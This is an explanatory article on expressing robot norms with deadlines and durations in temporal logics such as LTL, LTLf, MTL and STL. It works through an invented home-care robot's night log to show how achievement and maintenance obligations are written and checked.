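# Robot norms with deadlines and durations in temporal logic

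## What are norms with deadlines and durations, and what is temporal logic?

A norm is a rule about how an agent ought to behave, which the agent can break. Many norms for robots require the robot to do something before a deadline, or to keep something up for as long as some condition lasts. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about the order and timing of events. Roboticists and computer scientists use it to write timed norms as formulas, which a program can check against a record of what the robot did or use to plan what the robot does next.

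Take an invented home-care robot that looks after one resident and has three norms:

- N1: when the smoke alarm sounds, call the emergency line within 2 minutes.
- N2: keep noise under 45 dB while the resident sleeps.
- N3: hand over medicine within 10 minutes of the reminder and, if that is missed, tell the carer within 5 minutes.

Here is the robot's log for one night.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
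| 20:00 | The medicine reminder comes |
| 20:13 | The robot hands over the medicine |
| 20:14 | The robot tells the carer that the medicine was late |
| 22:00 | The resident falls asleep |
| 23:00 to 23:02 | The robot runs a vacuum at 50 dB |
| 02:00:00 | The smoke alarm sounds |
| 02:01:30 | The robot calls the emergency line |
| 06:00 | The resident wakes |

N2 covers only the noise that the robot makes, so the alarm does not count against it, and apart from the vacuum the robot stays under 45 dB all night. (The resident, conveniently, sleeps through the alarm.)

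The robot kept N1 with 30 seconds to spare. It broke N2 by 5 dB for two minutes. It also broke the first half of N3 because the medicine came three minutes late. The second half of N3 came into force at 20:10, when the ten minutes ran out, and the robot met it by sending the notice at 20:14, before the 20:15 deadline.

### Norms, triggers and deadlines

Norms may be ethical, social or legal. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, give one example of each: help an injured person, stay in the right lane when not passing, stop at a red light. A robot can break a norm and carry on, unlike other constraints, such as needing a charged battery to drive. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, similarly notes that breaching an obligation does not halt a company's business process,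 and that the company can often compensate for the breach. Norms can also arise from the violation of other norms, as Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) stress in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. For example, the duty to tell the carer arises only if the medicine is late.

The trigger of a norm is the event or condition that brings an obligation into force. The deadline is the moment or event by which the agent must have met the obligation, or at which the obligation stops applying. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) builds an obligation from a requirement, a trigger and a deadline. For N1, these are the call, the alarm, and the moment two minutes after the alarm. For N2, they are noise under 45 dB, the resident's falling asleep, and the resident's waking. A deadline therefore need not be a clock time. Nothing is due at 06:00, when the robot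 becomes free to make noise again.

Governatori sorts obligations by how long they stay in force and for how much of that time the agent must comply. A punctual obligation is in force at a single moment, when the agent must comply. Achievement and maintenance obligations stay in force over an interval, from a trigger to a deadline. An achievement obligation requires something to happen at least once in that interval, while a maintenance obligation requires something to stay true throughout it. His examples come from an Australian telecommunications code of 2012. A supplier must acknowledge a complaint immediately if the customer makes it in person or by telephone (punctual), and within 2 working days if it comes by email (achievement). While the supplier knows that a complaint about a disputed amount is unresolved and under investigation, it must take no credit management action over that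 amount (maintenance).

N1 and both halves of N3 are achievement obligations, and N2 is a maintenance obligation. The home-care robot has no punctual norm, though "announce yourself as you enter the bedroom" would be one. The robot can fulfill N1 with one call at any point in the two minutes, but any loud moment during sleep violates N2, so the vacuum broke N2 even though it ran for only 2 of the 480 minutes.

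Norms also differ in whether an act counts if it comes before the obligation begins, and whether it counts if it comes exactly at the deadline. Governatori calls an obligation preemptive if the agent can fulfil it before it comes into force. An Australian rule on reporting movements of cash is preemptive, since the report may come at any time before the cash moves, but an obligation to acknowledge a complaint is not, since nobody can acknowledge a complaint before it arrives. Suppose the resident asks for the medicine at 19:55, the robot hands it over, and the reminder comes at 20:00. The preemptive reading is safer here, because under the other reading the robot would owe a second dose. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* treats an act in the same step as the deadline as on time, while Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan count only earlier acts. English phrases such as "by ten past eight" leave this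 open, but a formula has to specify it.

### Traces

To apply a logic to the log, one first has to turn the log into a trace, the time-ordered sequence of states that the robot and its surroundings pass through. The designer picks a list of atomic propositions, simple statements that are either true or false at any moment. For the home-care robot, "alarm" could stand for "the smoke alarm starts to sound" and "call" for "the robot calls the emergency line". Each state in the trace is the set of propositions that are true in it. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the example of a robot that leaves its charger and drives through a small office, producing the trace {lab, charger, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, {kitchen, wifi}, {room, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, and so on.

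Tumova and colleagues describe two ways to divide time into the steps of a trace: adding a step whenever some proposition changes, or sampling the world at regular intervals. The choice matters for timed norms. If steps mark changes, the alarm and the call sit next to each other in the trace whether 90 seconds or 90 minutes passed between them. If the robot samples every 30 seconds, a call made 90 seconds after the alarm appears three steps later, so the trace shows the delay.

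### The operators of LTL

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes order in time along infinite traces. It has the usual connectives (not, and, or, if) plus operators for what holds along the trace. The table gives the four main operators, each with one trace on which the formula is true at the first step and one on which it is false. A dash marks a step where none of the formula's propositions holds, and dots mean that the trace continues the same way forever.

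| Formula | True at a step when | True on | False on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X call ("next") | the robot calls at the following step | –, call, –, –, … | call, –, –, –, … |
| F call ("eventually") | the robot calls at this step or a later one | –, –, –, call, –, … | –, –, –, –, … |
| G quiet ("always") | the robot is quiet at this step and every later one | quiet, quiet, quiet, … | quiet, –, quiet, quiet, … |
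| quiet U awake ("until") | the resident is awake at this step or a later one, and the robot is quiet at every step before that | quiet, quiet, awake, –, … | quiet, –, awake, –, … |

Eventually and always can both be defined using until. The formula φ U ψ is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j ≥ i and φ is true at every step k with i ≤ k < j. Eventually is a special case, since F φ is the same as "true U φ". Always can then be written as ¬F¬φ, since G φ means that "not φ" never happens. All three operators count the present step as part of the future, which Pnueli (1977) made an axiom in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*.

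The until operator (U) in LTL is stronger than the English word "until" because it requires the awaited event to happen. On a trace where the robot stays quiet forever and the resident never wakes, "quiet U awake" is false. A person who asks for quiet until she wakes doesn't guarantee that she will wake. LTL's release operator (R) expresses this weaker reading. The formula "awake R quiet" is true if the robot stays quiet up to and including the step at which the resident wakes, or forever if she never does.

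Temporal operators can be nested. G(alarm → F call) is true when every alarm has a call at the same step or later, and GF recharge is true when the robot recharges infinitely often. The order of the operators matters. Tumova and colleagues, for example, write a robot's requirement to keep off an epoxy floor, one part of a longer formula, as ¬G epoxy. Read literally, this means "not always on the epoxy", and a robot could satisfy it by leaving the epoxy once. The formula that keeps it off is G ¬epoxy, "always not on the epoxy".

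The formula G(alarm → F call) is true of the home-care robot's night, but it would also be true if the call had come at 05:00, three hours after the alarm, or if there had been no alarm. LTL's operators put steps in order, but, as Quartey (2026) notes in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, they do not by themselves fix any duration in seconds. In 1977, Pnueli listed the question of whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds as a separate domain and did not address it.

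### Traces that end

A robot's log is finite, because the robot is eventually switched off or logging stops. LTLf, which De Giacomo and Vardi introduced in 2013, is LTL over finite traces. According to *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020), its syntax is exactly that of LTL, but the two differ at the last step of a trace. In LTLf, X call ("next, call") is always false there because there is no next step. LTLf therefore also uses weak next, which is true at the last step and otherwise behaves like next. For example, if – marks a step without a call, X call is true on the two-step trace (–, call) and false on the one-step trace (–), while weak next call is true on both. Both formulas are false on (–, –).

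Other formulas also change their meaning. On a finite trace, GF recharge no longer means that the robot keeps recharging. It is true exactly when the robot is recharging at the last step, since that step too must have a recharge at or after it. If the home-care log had stopped at 02:01:00, G(alarm → F call) would be false of it under LTLf, although the robot still had a minute left to call. Anyone who applies LTLf to a log has to decide whether the log covers the whole run or stops partway through.

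### Adding the clock: MTL and STL

Plain LTL can express "within 2 minutes" by fixing the sampling rate and counting steps. With a sample every 30 seconds, N1's limit becomes "call now, or at the next step, or at the one after that", and so on up to four steps ahead, which makes five alternatives. With a sample every second, there are 121. The formula changes with the sampling rate and soon becomes unreadable as the rate increases.

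Metric temporal logic (MTL) puts the time bound on the operator instead. F[0, 2 min] call is true at a given moment if the robot calls between 0 and 2 minutes later. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies these bounded operators to quantities that vary continuously, such as distance or noise. Its basic statements compare a function of the signal with zero. For N2, the function could be 45 minus the noise level in decibels, which must be at least 0. This is slightly looser than "under 45 dB" because exactly 45 dB passes. While the vacuum runs, the function is −5. The section on lateness covers how to use such numbers as a grade.

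Here are the bounded operators on the home-care log.

| Formula | Evaluated at | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F[0, 2 min] call | 02:00:00 | True: the call comes after 1 min 30 s |
| F[0, 10 min] medicine | 20:00 | False: the medicine comes after 13 min |
| G[0, 30 min] noise ≤ 45 dB | 22:00 | True: the vacuum starts later |
| G[0, 8 h] noise ≤ 45 dB | 22:00 | False: 50 dB from 23:00 to 23:02 |
| noise ≤ 45 dB U[0, 8 h] awake | 00:00 | True: quiet until the waking at 06:00 |
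| noise ≤ 45 dB U[0, 8 h] awake | 22:00 | False: the vacuum runs before the waking |

The square brackets mean that the interval includes its end points, so a call at exactly 02:02:00 would satisfy the first formula. It would not if the interval excluded its upper end point. STL also quantifies over every instant, whereas a robot's microphone takes samples. If the robot records the noise level once a minute and drops a pan between two readings, the recorded trace satisfies the formula even though the actual noise that night violated it.

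Bounded operators can combine a trigger, a deadline and a duration in one formula. Maler and Ničković give an example from circuit testing in which the size of one signal must fall below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger signal rising, and then stay there for at least 300. A similar household norm would require noise to drop below 30 dB within 10 minutes of the resident falling asleep, and then stay below that level for an hour.

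The extra expressiveness makes verification and synthesis (the automatic construction of behaviour that satisfies a formula) harder. Tumova and colleagues report that both are generally decidable for LTL, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with a correct answer, but generally undecidable for STL. They place MTL between the two because it has time bounds but still works with the discrete graphs that LTL planners search.

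### Automata and Markov decision processes

An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace step by step and accepts or rejects it. Two states are enough for G(alarm → F call), "no call due" and "call due". On the home-care log, the automaton starts in "no call due", moves to "call due" at 02:00:00, returns at 02:01:30, and is still in "no call due" when the log ends, so it accepts. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton of this kind, and Neufeld and colleagues base their method for learning agents on this fact. An infinite trace has no final state, so a Büchi automaton, the usual kind for LTL, accepts if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. To check the two-minute deadline as well, an automaton needs either extra states that count ticks or a clock. Automata with clocks are called timed automata.

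Not every automaton can be translated into an LTLf formula. For example, a norm might require a robot to give a tablet every second day and allow but not require one on the days in between. If the trace has one step per day and records only the tablets, a small automaton can check this by alternating between two states, but no LTLf formula can express the norm.

A Markov decision process (MDP) models choices whose outcomes are partly random. It has states, actions, probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action, and usually a reward for each move. A home-care robot that sets off for the kitchen might arrive with probability 0.95 and find the door shut with probability 0.05. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and a learning agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. If each state is labeled with the propositions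 true in it, every run through the MDP produces a trace that can be checked against a formula.

Timed norms do not fit this model directly. If the robot is standing in the kitchen at 20:12 with the medicine in its hand, whether it is late depends on when the reminder came, and a state that records only the robot's position and what it holds does not include that time. Such norms are non-Markovian, meaning that they depend on the history as well as the present state. The standard remedy is to add the automaton's state to the MDP state, so that the present state includes facts such as "call due" or "medicine due".

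### Where temporal logic came from

Temporal logic began in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* credits Arthur Prior with inventing tense logic, which he developed largely to clarify old problems about determinism, divine foreknowledge and human freedom. Pnueli took a fragment of it into computer science in 1977 to reason about programs such as operating systems, which are not supposed to finish and so cannot be judged by their final output. He needed only two operators, F and G, because he cared about two types of property: something holds throughout, or whenever one thing happens another eventually follows. He also remarked in passing that his general framework covers programs for driving robots, though all his examples concern ordinary software.

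Maler and Ničković introduced STL in 2004 to check recorded signals automatically against a specification. In robotics, Tumova and colleagues cite planning work with LTL by Kloetzer and Belta from 2008 and by Kress-Gazit and others from 2009. The 2009 work used only LTL formulas of the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the robot reaches its goal", which keeps the computation manageable.

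Work on norms came to the subject separately, through law and business contracts. The three kinds of timed obligation come from a 2007 paper by Governatori and others, which Neufeld and colleagues still cite for them in 2026. By 2018 Kasenberg and Scheutz were writing norms for artificial agents as LTL formulas and planning with them. Their method could handle conflicting norms, but Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan point out that the paper mentions neither permissions nor obligations that arise from a violation, such as the home-care robot's duty to tell the carer.

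## How are achievement and maintenance obligations written as formulas?

A designer can write an obligation as two formulas, a compliance specification that is true of a trace when the agent kept the norm and a violation specification that is true when the agent broke it. Neufeld and colleagues give both in LTLf for punctual, maintenance and achievement obligations. They write β for the trigger, α for what the agent must do or keep true, and δ for the deadline.

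| Obligation | Compliance specification | Violation specification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Punctual | G(β → α) | F(β ∧ ¬α) |
| Maintenance | G(β → (δ R α)) | F(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
| Achievement | G(β → (α R ¬δ)) | F(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |

The formulas cover compliance only. Neufeld and colleagues hold that no LTLf formula expresses obligation itself, an objection with its own section later.

A punctual obligation is met if, whenever the trigger holds, α holds at that same step. It is violated if at some step the trigger holds and α does not. A maintenance obligation is met if, from each trigger on, α holds up to and including the step of the deadline, or to the end of the trace if the deadline never comes. It is violated if, after some trigger, α fails at a step that no deadline precedes. An achievement obligation is met if, from each trigger on, there is no deadline up to and including the step at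 which the agent does α. It is violated if, after some trigger, the deadline comes and the agent has not done α at any earlier step. The achievement formula sounds backwards in English because it restricts the deadline, which the agent usually cannot control, so the agent can make sure the formula is true only by doing α before the deadline.

Each violation specification is the negation of the compliance specification beside it. "Always φ" is false exactly when φ is false at some step, so ¬G(β → φ) becomes F¬(β → φ). An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so this formula becomes F(β ∧ ¬φ). Substituting α for φ gives the punctual violation. The other two violations follow from the definition of release, φ R ψ = ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ). So ¬(δ R α) is ¬δ U ¬α, and ¬(α R ¬δ) is ¬α U δ.

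In one example from Neufeld and colleagues, a merchant who is at home must reach the market before sunset. The violation is F(home ∧ (¬market U sundown)), although they leave out the inner brackets. The brackets matter because an until formula is true at any step where its second part is true. If a program read the violation as F((home ∧ ¬market) U sundown), the formula would be true of every trace that contains a sunset.

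### Deadlines in clock time

MTL and STL put the time limit on the operator, so a clock deadline can be written without δ. An obligation to achieve α within d minutes of the trigger β is written G(β → F[0, d] α). Its violation is F(β ∧ G[0, d] ¬α), meaning that β holds at some moment and α stays false throughout the next d minutes. An obligation to maintain α for d minutes is written G(β → G[0, d] α), and its violation is F(β ∧ F[0, d] ¬α).

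The table lists the home-care robot's norms, where "sleep" and "wake" mark the moments when the resident falls asleep and wakes, and "quiet" means noise ≤ 45 dB.

| Norm | Compliance specification | Violation specification | On the night's log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N1 | G(alarm → F[0, 2 min] call) | F(alarm ∧ G[0, 2 min] ¬call) | Kept: alarm at 02:00:00, call at 02:01:30 |
| N2 | G(sleep → (wake R quiet)) | F(sleep ∧ (¬wake U ¬quiet)) | Broken: vacuum at 23:00, waking at 06:00 |
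| N3, first half | G(reminder → F[0, 10 min] medicine) | F(reminder ∧ G[0, 10 min] ¬medicine) | Broken: reminder at 20:00, medicine at 20:13 |

N2 keeps the release operator because its deadline is an event, the resident's waking, and nobody knows the time of that event in advance.

The time limit can also be zero. *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines* (Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, 2013) represents a norm as a trigger, a content and a "time to fulfil", which can be 0. In its example, a hotel employee must make sure the entrance is unlocked as soon as a client stands at it. In MTL this is G(client → F[0, 0] unlocked), which is equivalent to the punctual formula G(client → unlocked).

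Some norms are timed from the end of a condition. Akinkunmi and Babalola (2018), in *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming*, describe a robot sweeper that must start sweeping no later than 5 minutes after snow stops falling. If "stops" is true at the moment the snow ends, the formula is G(stops → F[0, 5 min] sweep). They also mention a ban on parking from the start of rain until 15 minutes after it ends. If "rain" is true at every rainy moment, the formula is G(rain → G[0, 15 min] ¬parked). Each rainy moment forbids parking for the next 15 minutes, so the last one determines when the ban ends.

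### Acting exactly at the deadline

The remaining choices are easier to explain with an event as the deadline. Suppose the carer drops the ten minutes from N3 and instead requires the robot to hand over the medicine after the reminder and before dinner. Then β is "reminder", α is "medicine" and δ is "dinner". In the traces below, a dash marks a step where none of these happens, and a plus sign joins events in the same step.

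In the trace (reminder, –, –, medicine+dinner), the robot breaks the norm even though the medicine comes in the same step as dinner. The violation formula contains "¬medicine U dinner", which is true at the first step because dinner comes at the fourth and there is no medicine at the first three. Medicine at the fourth step does not change this. A designer who wants to accept the medicine in the same step as dinner can write the violation as F(β ∧ (¬α U (δ ∧ ¬α))) and compliance as G(β → (α R (δ → α))).

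The original formula is even stricter when the trigger and the deadline coincide. On (medicine+reminder+dinner, –, –, –), the robot acts at once and still breaks the norm. This is more likely with a deadline that stays true, such as "the sun is down", since any merchant at home after dark would immediately be in violation. The problem doesn't arise in the experiment by Neufeld and colleagues because their merchant cannot turn back, and so never returns home at night.

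One way to avoid the problem is to let δ mark the first moment that is too late. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) do this in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, in an example where a customer must pay within 30 days of receiving an invoice. Their violation rule fires on day 31 if the obligation to pay still holds then, and the obligation ends one day after payment. Payment on day 30 is therefore on time and payment on day 31 is a violation, as in the formula of Neufeld and colleagues with δ on day 31.

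This works for days, but continuous time has no first instant after the two-minute mark. *Specifying Deadlines with Continuous Time Using Deontic and Temporal Logic* (Dignum and Kuiper, 1998) argues that definitions of deadlines that work in discrete time run into several problems in continuous time and need a new framework. For a simple limit like N1's, MTL handles the boundary by including or excluding the end point of the interval. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk count an act at the exact deadline as on time. Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star*, where their software monitors duties attached to the use of data.

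### A deadline that never arrives

On the trace (reminder, –, –, –), the resident skips dinner, so the deadline never occurs. The achievement formula is therefore true, and the robot complies without ever handing over the medicine, which few carers would accept.

Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest (2020), in *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation*, get the opposite verdict. Their definition of compliance requires the act to take place, with no deadline between the trigger and the act, which in LTLf is G(β → (¬δ U α)). To guarantee a definite verdict on every trace, they also assume that the last step of each trace is a deadline, though they concede that in the real world an obligation can still be open when a trace ends.

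The assumption matters more for maintenance obligations, because their definition requires a deadline to arrive. Suppose someone switches the robot off before the resident wakes, so the trace is (sleep+quiet, quiet, quiet, quiet). The robot would violate the obligation without the assumption, even though it stayed quiet, but complies with it, which agrees with the formula "wake R quiet".

### Acting before the trigger

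In the trace (medicine, reminder, –, dinner), the robot hands over the medicine before the reminder. G(β → (α R ¬δ)) is false on this trace because only acts from the trigger onwards count towards α R ¬δ. The formula is therefore non-preemptive, and the robot would have to give a second dose to satisfy it.

Replacing only the outer G with "α R" gives a preemptive version, α R (β → (α R ¬δ)). Its negation, the violation specification, is ¬α U (β ∧ (¬α U δ)). The obligation is violated if there is no medicine up to some reminder and none from then until dinner. This matches Governatori's definition, under which the agent violates a preemptive obligation only if the obligation's content is absent at every step from the start of the trace to the last step at which the obligation is in force.

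However, the preemptive formula fails on repeated duties. In the two-day sequence (medicine, reminder, dinner, reminder, dinner), the first day's dose satisfies the formula for both days and for every day after that. Akinkunmi and Babalola raise the same difficulty about an earlier formalism that stores an obligation as an act and a deadline. The record of an act can wrongly discharge later obligations unless the system deletes it once it has discharged one. A sensible norm would accept only medicine taken within, say, the last hour. This requires operators that refer to the past, which a later section covers.

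The preemptive formula can be unnecessary if α is a lasting condition, such as "the resident has had tonight's dose". If the resident took the dose early, α is still true when the reminder comes, which satisfies the ordinary non-preemptive formula. In Hindriks and van Riemsdijk's semantics, a norm creates no obligation if its content already holds. In the traces of Colombo Tosatto and colleagues, each state keeps the facts that earlier tasks established until a later task negates them, so an act before the trigger can satisfy even a definition that refers only to steps after the trigger. A designer should settle whether α is an event or a condition before choosing between preemptive and non-preemptive formulas.

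### Repeated triggers

Because of the G at the front, the formula applies at every step where the trigger holds. On (reminder, medicine, reminder, –, dinner) the robot breaks the norm because no medicine follows the second reminder. On (reminder, reminder, medicine, –, dinner) one dose is enough for both reminders. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* contains a lemma for triggers that share a deadline. For an achievement obligation, a checker can look at only the later trigger, since an act that follows it also follows the earlier one. For a maintenance obligation, it can look at only the earlier trigger, since a condition that holds from then until the deadline also holds from the later trigger onward.

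A single act can satisfy more obligations than it should. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk describe a person who has two weeks to pay a 50 euro fine and receives a second 50 euro fine before the two weeks are up. One payment after the second fine would satisfy G(fine → F[0, 14 days] pay) for both fines. Their own framework records the two deadlines separately, but one of its rules ends every obligation with a given content as soon as that content is achieved, so one payment would still discharge both obligations. Using a separate proposition for each payment solves the problem in both cases. A home-care robot that hands out two drugs likewise needs a proposition for each drug.

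When a norm has a clock deadline, each step at which its trigger is true can start a new deadline. Suppose an alarm keeps ringing and each step lasts one minute, as in (alarm, alarm+call, alarm, alarm, –). If "alarm" is true for as long as the bell rings, G(alarm → F[0, 2 min] call) is false of this trace, because the third step starts a new two-minute window with no call in it. The robot would have to keep calling the emergency line until the bell stopped. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk prevent a continuous alarm from moving the deadline by letting the first application of a norm block later ones while its obligation is open. In this trace, however, the call at the second step ends the obligation, so the alarm at the third step creates a new one even in their framework. It would not create one if the content of the obligation were a lasting condition such as "someone has called the emergency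 line". Hindriks and van Riemsdijk also note that blocking may be unnecessary if the trigger is the event of the alarm starting, which is how N1 uses "alarm".

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk contrast the alarm with a loudspeaker announcement, repeated after 2 minutes, that everyone must leave the building within 10 minutes. They argue that the second announcement cancels the first deadline, so people have until minute 12. The plain formula G(announce → F[0, 10 min] leave) keeps both deadlines, so anyone who leaves at minute 11 violates it. The formula G(announce → (leave ∨ F(0, 10 min] (leave ∨ announce))) lets the deadline shift, because it requires each announcement to be followed within 10 minutes by either departure or a new announcement. The round bracket excludes the present moment, so an announcement cannot renew itself. A speaker who repeated the message every nine minutes could still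 postpone the deadline forever, so they add a rule against endless chains of shifts.

### Duties that outlast the deadline

The achievement formula is false for both (reminder, –, dinner, medicine) and (reminder, –, dinner, –), so it does not distinguish a robot that is late from one that never acts. It also does not specify whether the medicine is still due after dinner.

Governatori and colleagues (2007) point out that whether an obligation survives a missed deadline varies from norm to norm. A customer who misses the date on an invoice still has to pay, whereas a baker who misses the wedding has no reason to deliver the cake. Obligations that survive their own violation are called perdurant in this literature. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, a later paper by Governatori alone, gives an example from the Australian telecommunications code. The code's main clause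 requires a supplier to acknowledge complaints, and its sub-clauses add the deadlines, so a supplier who misses a deadline must still send the acknowledgement.

LTLf can express the same legal structure by keeping the deadline formula and adding a second one, G(reminder → F medicine), for the duty that persists after the deadline. A robot that acts late breaks only the deadline formula, while a robot that never acts breaks both. Logics built for legal rules can instead use different operators for duties that persist and duties that don't. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) has four operators for achievement obligations, one for each combination of preemptive or not and perdurant or not, and a single operator for maintenance.

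A formal definition of violation can easily mishandle late acts. Akaichi and colleagues give the example of a doctor who must sign a diagnostic report within 12 hours of a patient's discharge. Their definition counts an obligation as violated if the deadline has passed and there is no record of the act. If the doctor signed after 13 hours, a record would exist, so the obligation would no longer count as violated, but it would not count as fulfilled either. Their algorithm, however, classifies a late signature as a violation, which is surely the intended reading.

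### Obligations as intervals in force

The work on business compliance starts from a different kind of description. Governatori uses two functions. One gives the obligations in force at each step of a trace, and the other gives the facts that hold there. If an obligation is in force from step n to step m, its type determines what counts as a violation:

- The agent violates a non-preemptive achievement obligation if the content is absent at every step from n to m.
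- The agent violates a maintenance obligation if the content is absent at one or more steps from n to m.

These conditions are the two until formulas with the step numbers written out. For an obligation with one trigger and a deadline that does arrive, the two approaches give the same verdict, provided that δ sits at the right step. That step differs between the formulas of Neufeld and colleagues. Their maintenance formula still requires α at the step where δ holds, so δ marks step m. Their achievement formula does not accept an act at that step, so δ marks step m + 1. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues include the deadline step in the interval for both types. Someone who translates rules from one system to the other without noticing this will be wrong by one step on every achievement obligation. (To let the robot make noise at the very step at which the resident wakes, N2 would need "wake R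 (quiet ∨ wake)".)

The interval definitions also contain small errors. Read literally, the achievement clause in *Proving Regulatory Compliance* excludes any deadline before the act, even one before the trigger. In the sequence (reminder, medicine, dinner, reminder, medicine), the second day's dose would not satisfy the clause because of the first day's dinner. The 2020 paper by the same three researchers includes the missing condition that the deadline must not fall between the trigger and the act.

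The approaches also treat cancellation differently. If the carer gives the medicine herself at 20:04 and cancels the robot's duty, the obligation has been in force from 20:00 to 20:04 and the robot has given no medicine. Read literally, Governatori's definition makes this a violation, because the definition does not depend on why the obligation ended. In the framework of Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, a cancelled obligation disappears before its deadline, so there is no violation. In MTL, the designer has to include cancellation in the norm, as in G(reminder → F[0, 10 min] (medicine ∨ cancel)).

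### When a violation becomes detectable

The robot's breach of N2 became certain when the vacuum started at 23:00, seven hours before the deadline. Its breach of N3 became certain only after 20:10, and this would be true even if it had spent the ten minutes on its charger. Fulfilment follows the opposite pattern, since the robot met N1 as soon as it called at 02:01:30, but on a quiet night nobody can confirm that it met N2 until the resident wakes.

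The same contrast appears in the mathematics of MTL. *A Simple Obligation to Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (2026) tracks the pending parts of a formula as time passes. A pending "until" with a time bound cannot outlast its waiting time, whereas its dual, the bounded form of release, simply lapses when the time is up. An achievement obligation such as F[0, 10 min] medicine is of the until type, and G[0, 30 min] quiet is of the release type. ("Obligation" in that paper is a technical term for such a pending part and has nothing to do with norms.)

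Without a deadline, an achievement obligation becomes G(reminder → F medicine). Suppose the robot's log so far is (reminder, –, –, –, –). However long the log grows, the medicine might still come at the next step, so no finite part of an endless trace can establish a violation. LTLf does make the formula false on this log, but only by treating the end of the log as the end of the run, which in effect supplies a deadline. A finite log can, however, establish a violation of the maintenance obligation without a deadline, G(sleep → G quiet). In (sleep+quiet, quiet, –, quiet, quiet), the noise at the third step violates it, whatever happens later.

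*Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) recounts how Manna and Pnueli classified properties of infinite traces by how many of a trace's prefixes, its finite beginnings, must pass some test. A safety property requires every prefix to pass, so a single failed prefix proves a violation. Maintenance obligations are safety properties. A recurrence property requires infinitely many prefixes to pass. The achievement obligation G(reminder → F medicine) is a recurrence property because it is true exactly when infinitely many prefixes end with no medicine outstanding. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, because every prefix must then pass the test that no deadline has arrived with the medicine still outstanding.

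This is why researchers who study norms for agents insist on deadlines. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk give the example of a seller who must hand over a receipt after payment, with no deadline. Nobody could ever show that she had broken the norm, because she could always promise to do it later. Akaichi and colleagues allow obligations without a deadline and accept that these are never violated. For example, one of their hospital rules requires a doctor to draw up a treatment plan and share it with the patient once the laboratory results are ready. Under their definitions, the monitor would never report a violation, even if the plan never came.

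A monitor may detect a missed deadline late. In Hindriks and van Riemsdijk's framework, a violation appears at the first recorded state after the deadline, which can be much later if states are far apart. If the home-care robot takes a reading every 30 seconds and fails to call after an alarm at 02:00:00, the reading at 02:02:00 is still within N1's limit, so the violation first appears at 02:02:30. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk suggest tying the longest allowed gap between readings to how often the organisation's monitoring mechanism checks for violations.

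## What can a temporal formula say that a rule about the present state cannot?

Every formula so far connects a trigger at one moment with an act or condition at another. The simpler alternative is a static rule base, a list of if-then rules whose conditions mention only the present state. "If the smoke alarm starts to sound, call the emergency line" is such a rule, and a robot that can place the call at once needs nothing more to keep N1. Such a rule is also enough for N2 if the robot can see whether the resident is asleep. N3 is harder because fetching medicine takes time. By the time the robot reaches the dispenser, the reminder is over and the present state no longer shows that there was one.

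### Two histories that end in the same state

Suppose the carer adds a norm to N3 forbidding a second dose before the next reminder. On Monday and Tuesday the reminder comes at 20:00. On Monday the robot hands over the medicine at 20:03, but on Tuesday it goes to answer the door and nobody gets any medicine. At 20:05 on both evenings the robot stands by the bed with empty hands, the resident is awake, and everything else in view is the same. Yet on Monday the robot must not give another dose, while on Tuesday it has five minutes left to give one.

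A static rule base assigns an instruction to each observed state, so it gives the same instruction at 20:05 on both evenings. Adding the time of day to the state does not help, because rules that make the robot fetch the medicine at a given minute up to 20:10 do so on both evenings. The robot therefore gives a double dose on Monday or misses the dose on Tuesday. If it chooses at random and fetches the medicine by 20:10 with probability p, it overdoses the resident with probability p on Monday and breaks N3 with probability 1 − p on Tuesday.

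The argument holds only if the two evenings look the same. If the dispenser had a window showing whether tonight's slot was empty, a static rule could refer to the slot, because the dispenser would hold a record of the past.

Such records are easy to overlook. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, describe a care robot that must give care exactly when the patient's last signal was consent. The patient signals only now and then. The state has three propositions: whether the robot gave care at the previous step, whether the patient is consenting now, and whether she is withdrawing consent now. They argue that the right action depends on information missing from the state whenever there is no signal. However, three static rules are enough: give care on consent, stop on withdrawal, and otherwise repeat the previous step's action. From the first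 signal on, a robot with these rules obeys the norm, because its own last action records the last signal. The record is fragile, though. If the robot skips one round of care to recharge, it will not resume until the patient consents again. (Their paper mainly compares two ways of learning from observed behaviour, inferring a reward function and inferring norms, and argues for the second. A later section covers the limits of reward functions.)

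### What the operators add

The table gives one household norm for each kind of requirement that involves more than one moment.

| Requirement | Norm | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order | After a reminder, check who is in the bed before handing over medicine | G(reminder → (check R ¬medicine)) |
| Duration | Leave the warning sign out for 20 minutes after mopping | G(mopped → G[0, 20 min] sign) |
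| Deadline | Call within 2 minutes of the alarm (N1) | G(alarm → F[0, 2 min] call) |
| Repetition | Look in on the resident at least once an hour | G F[0, 1 h] visit |
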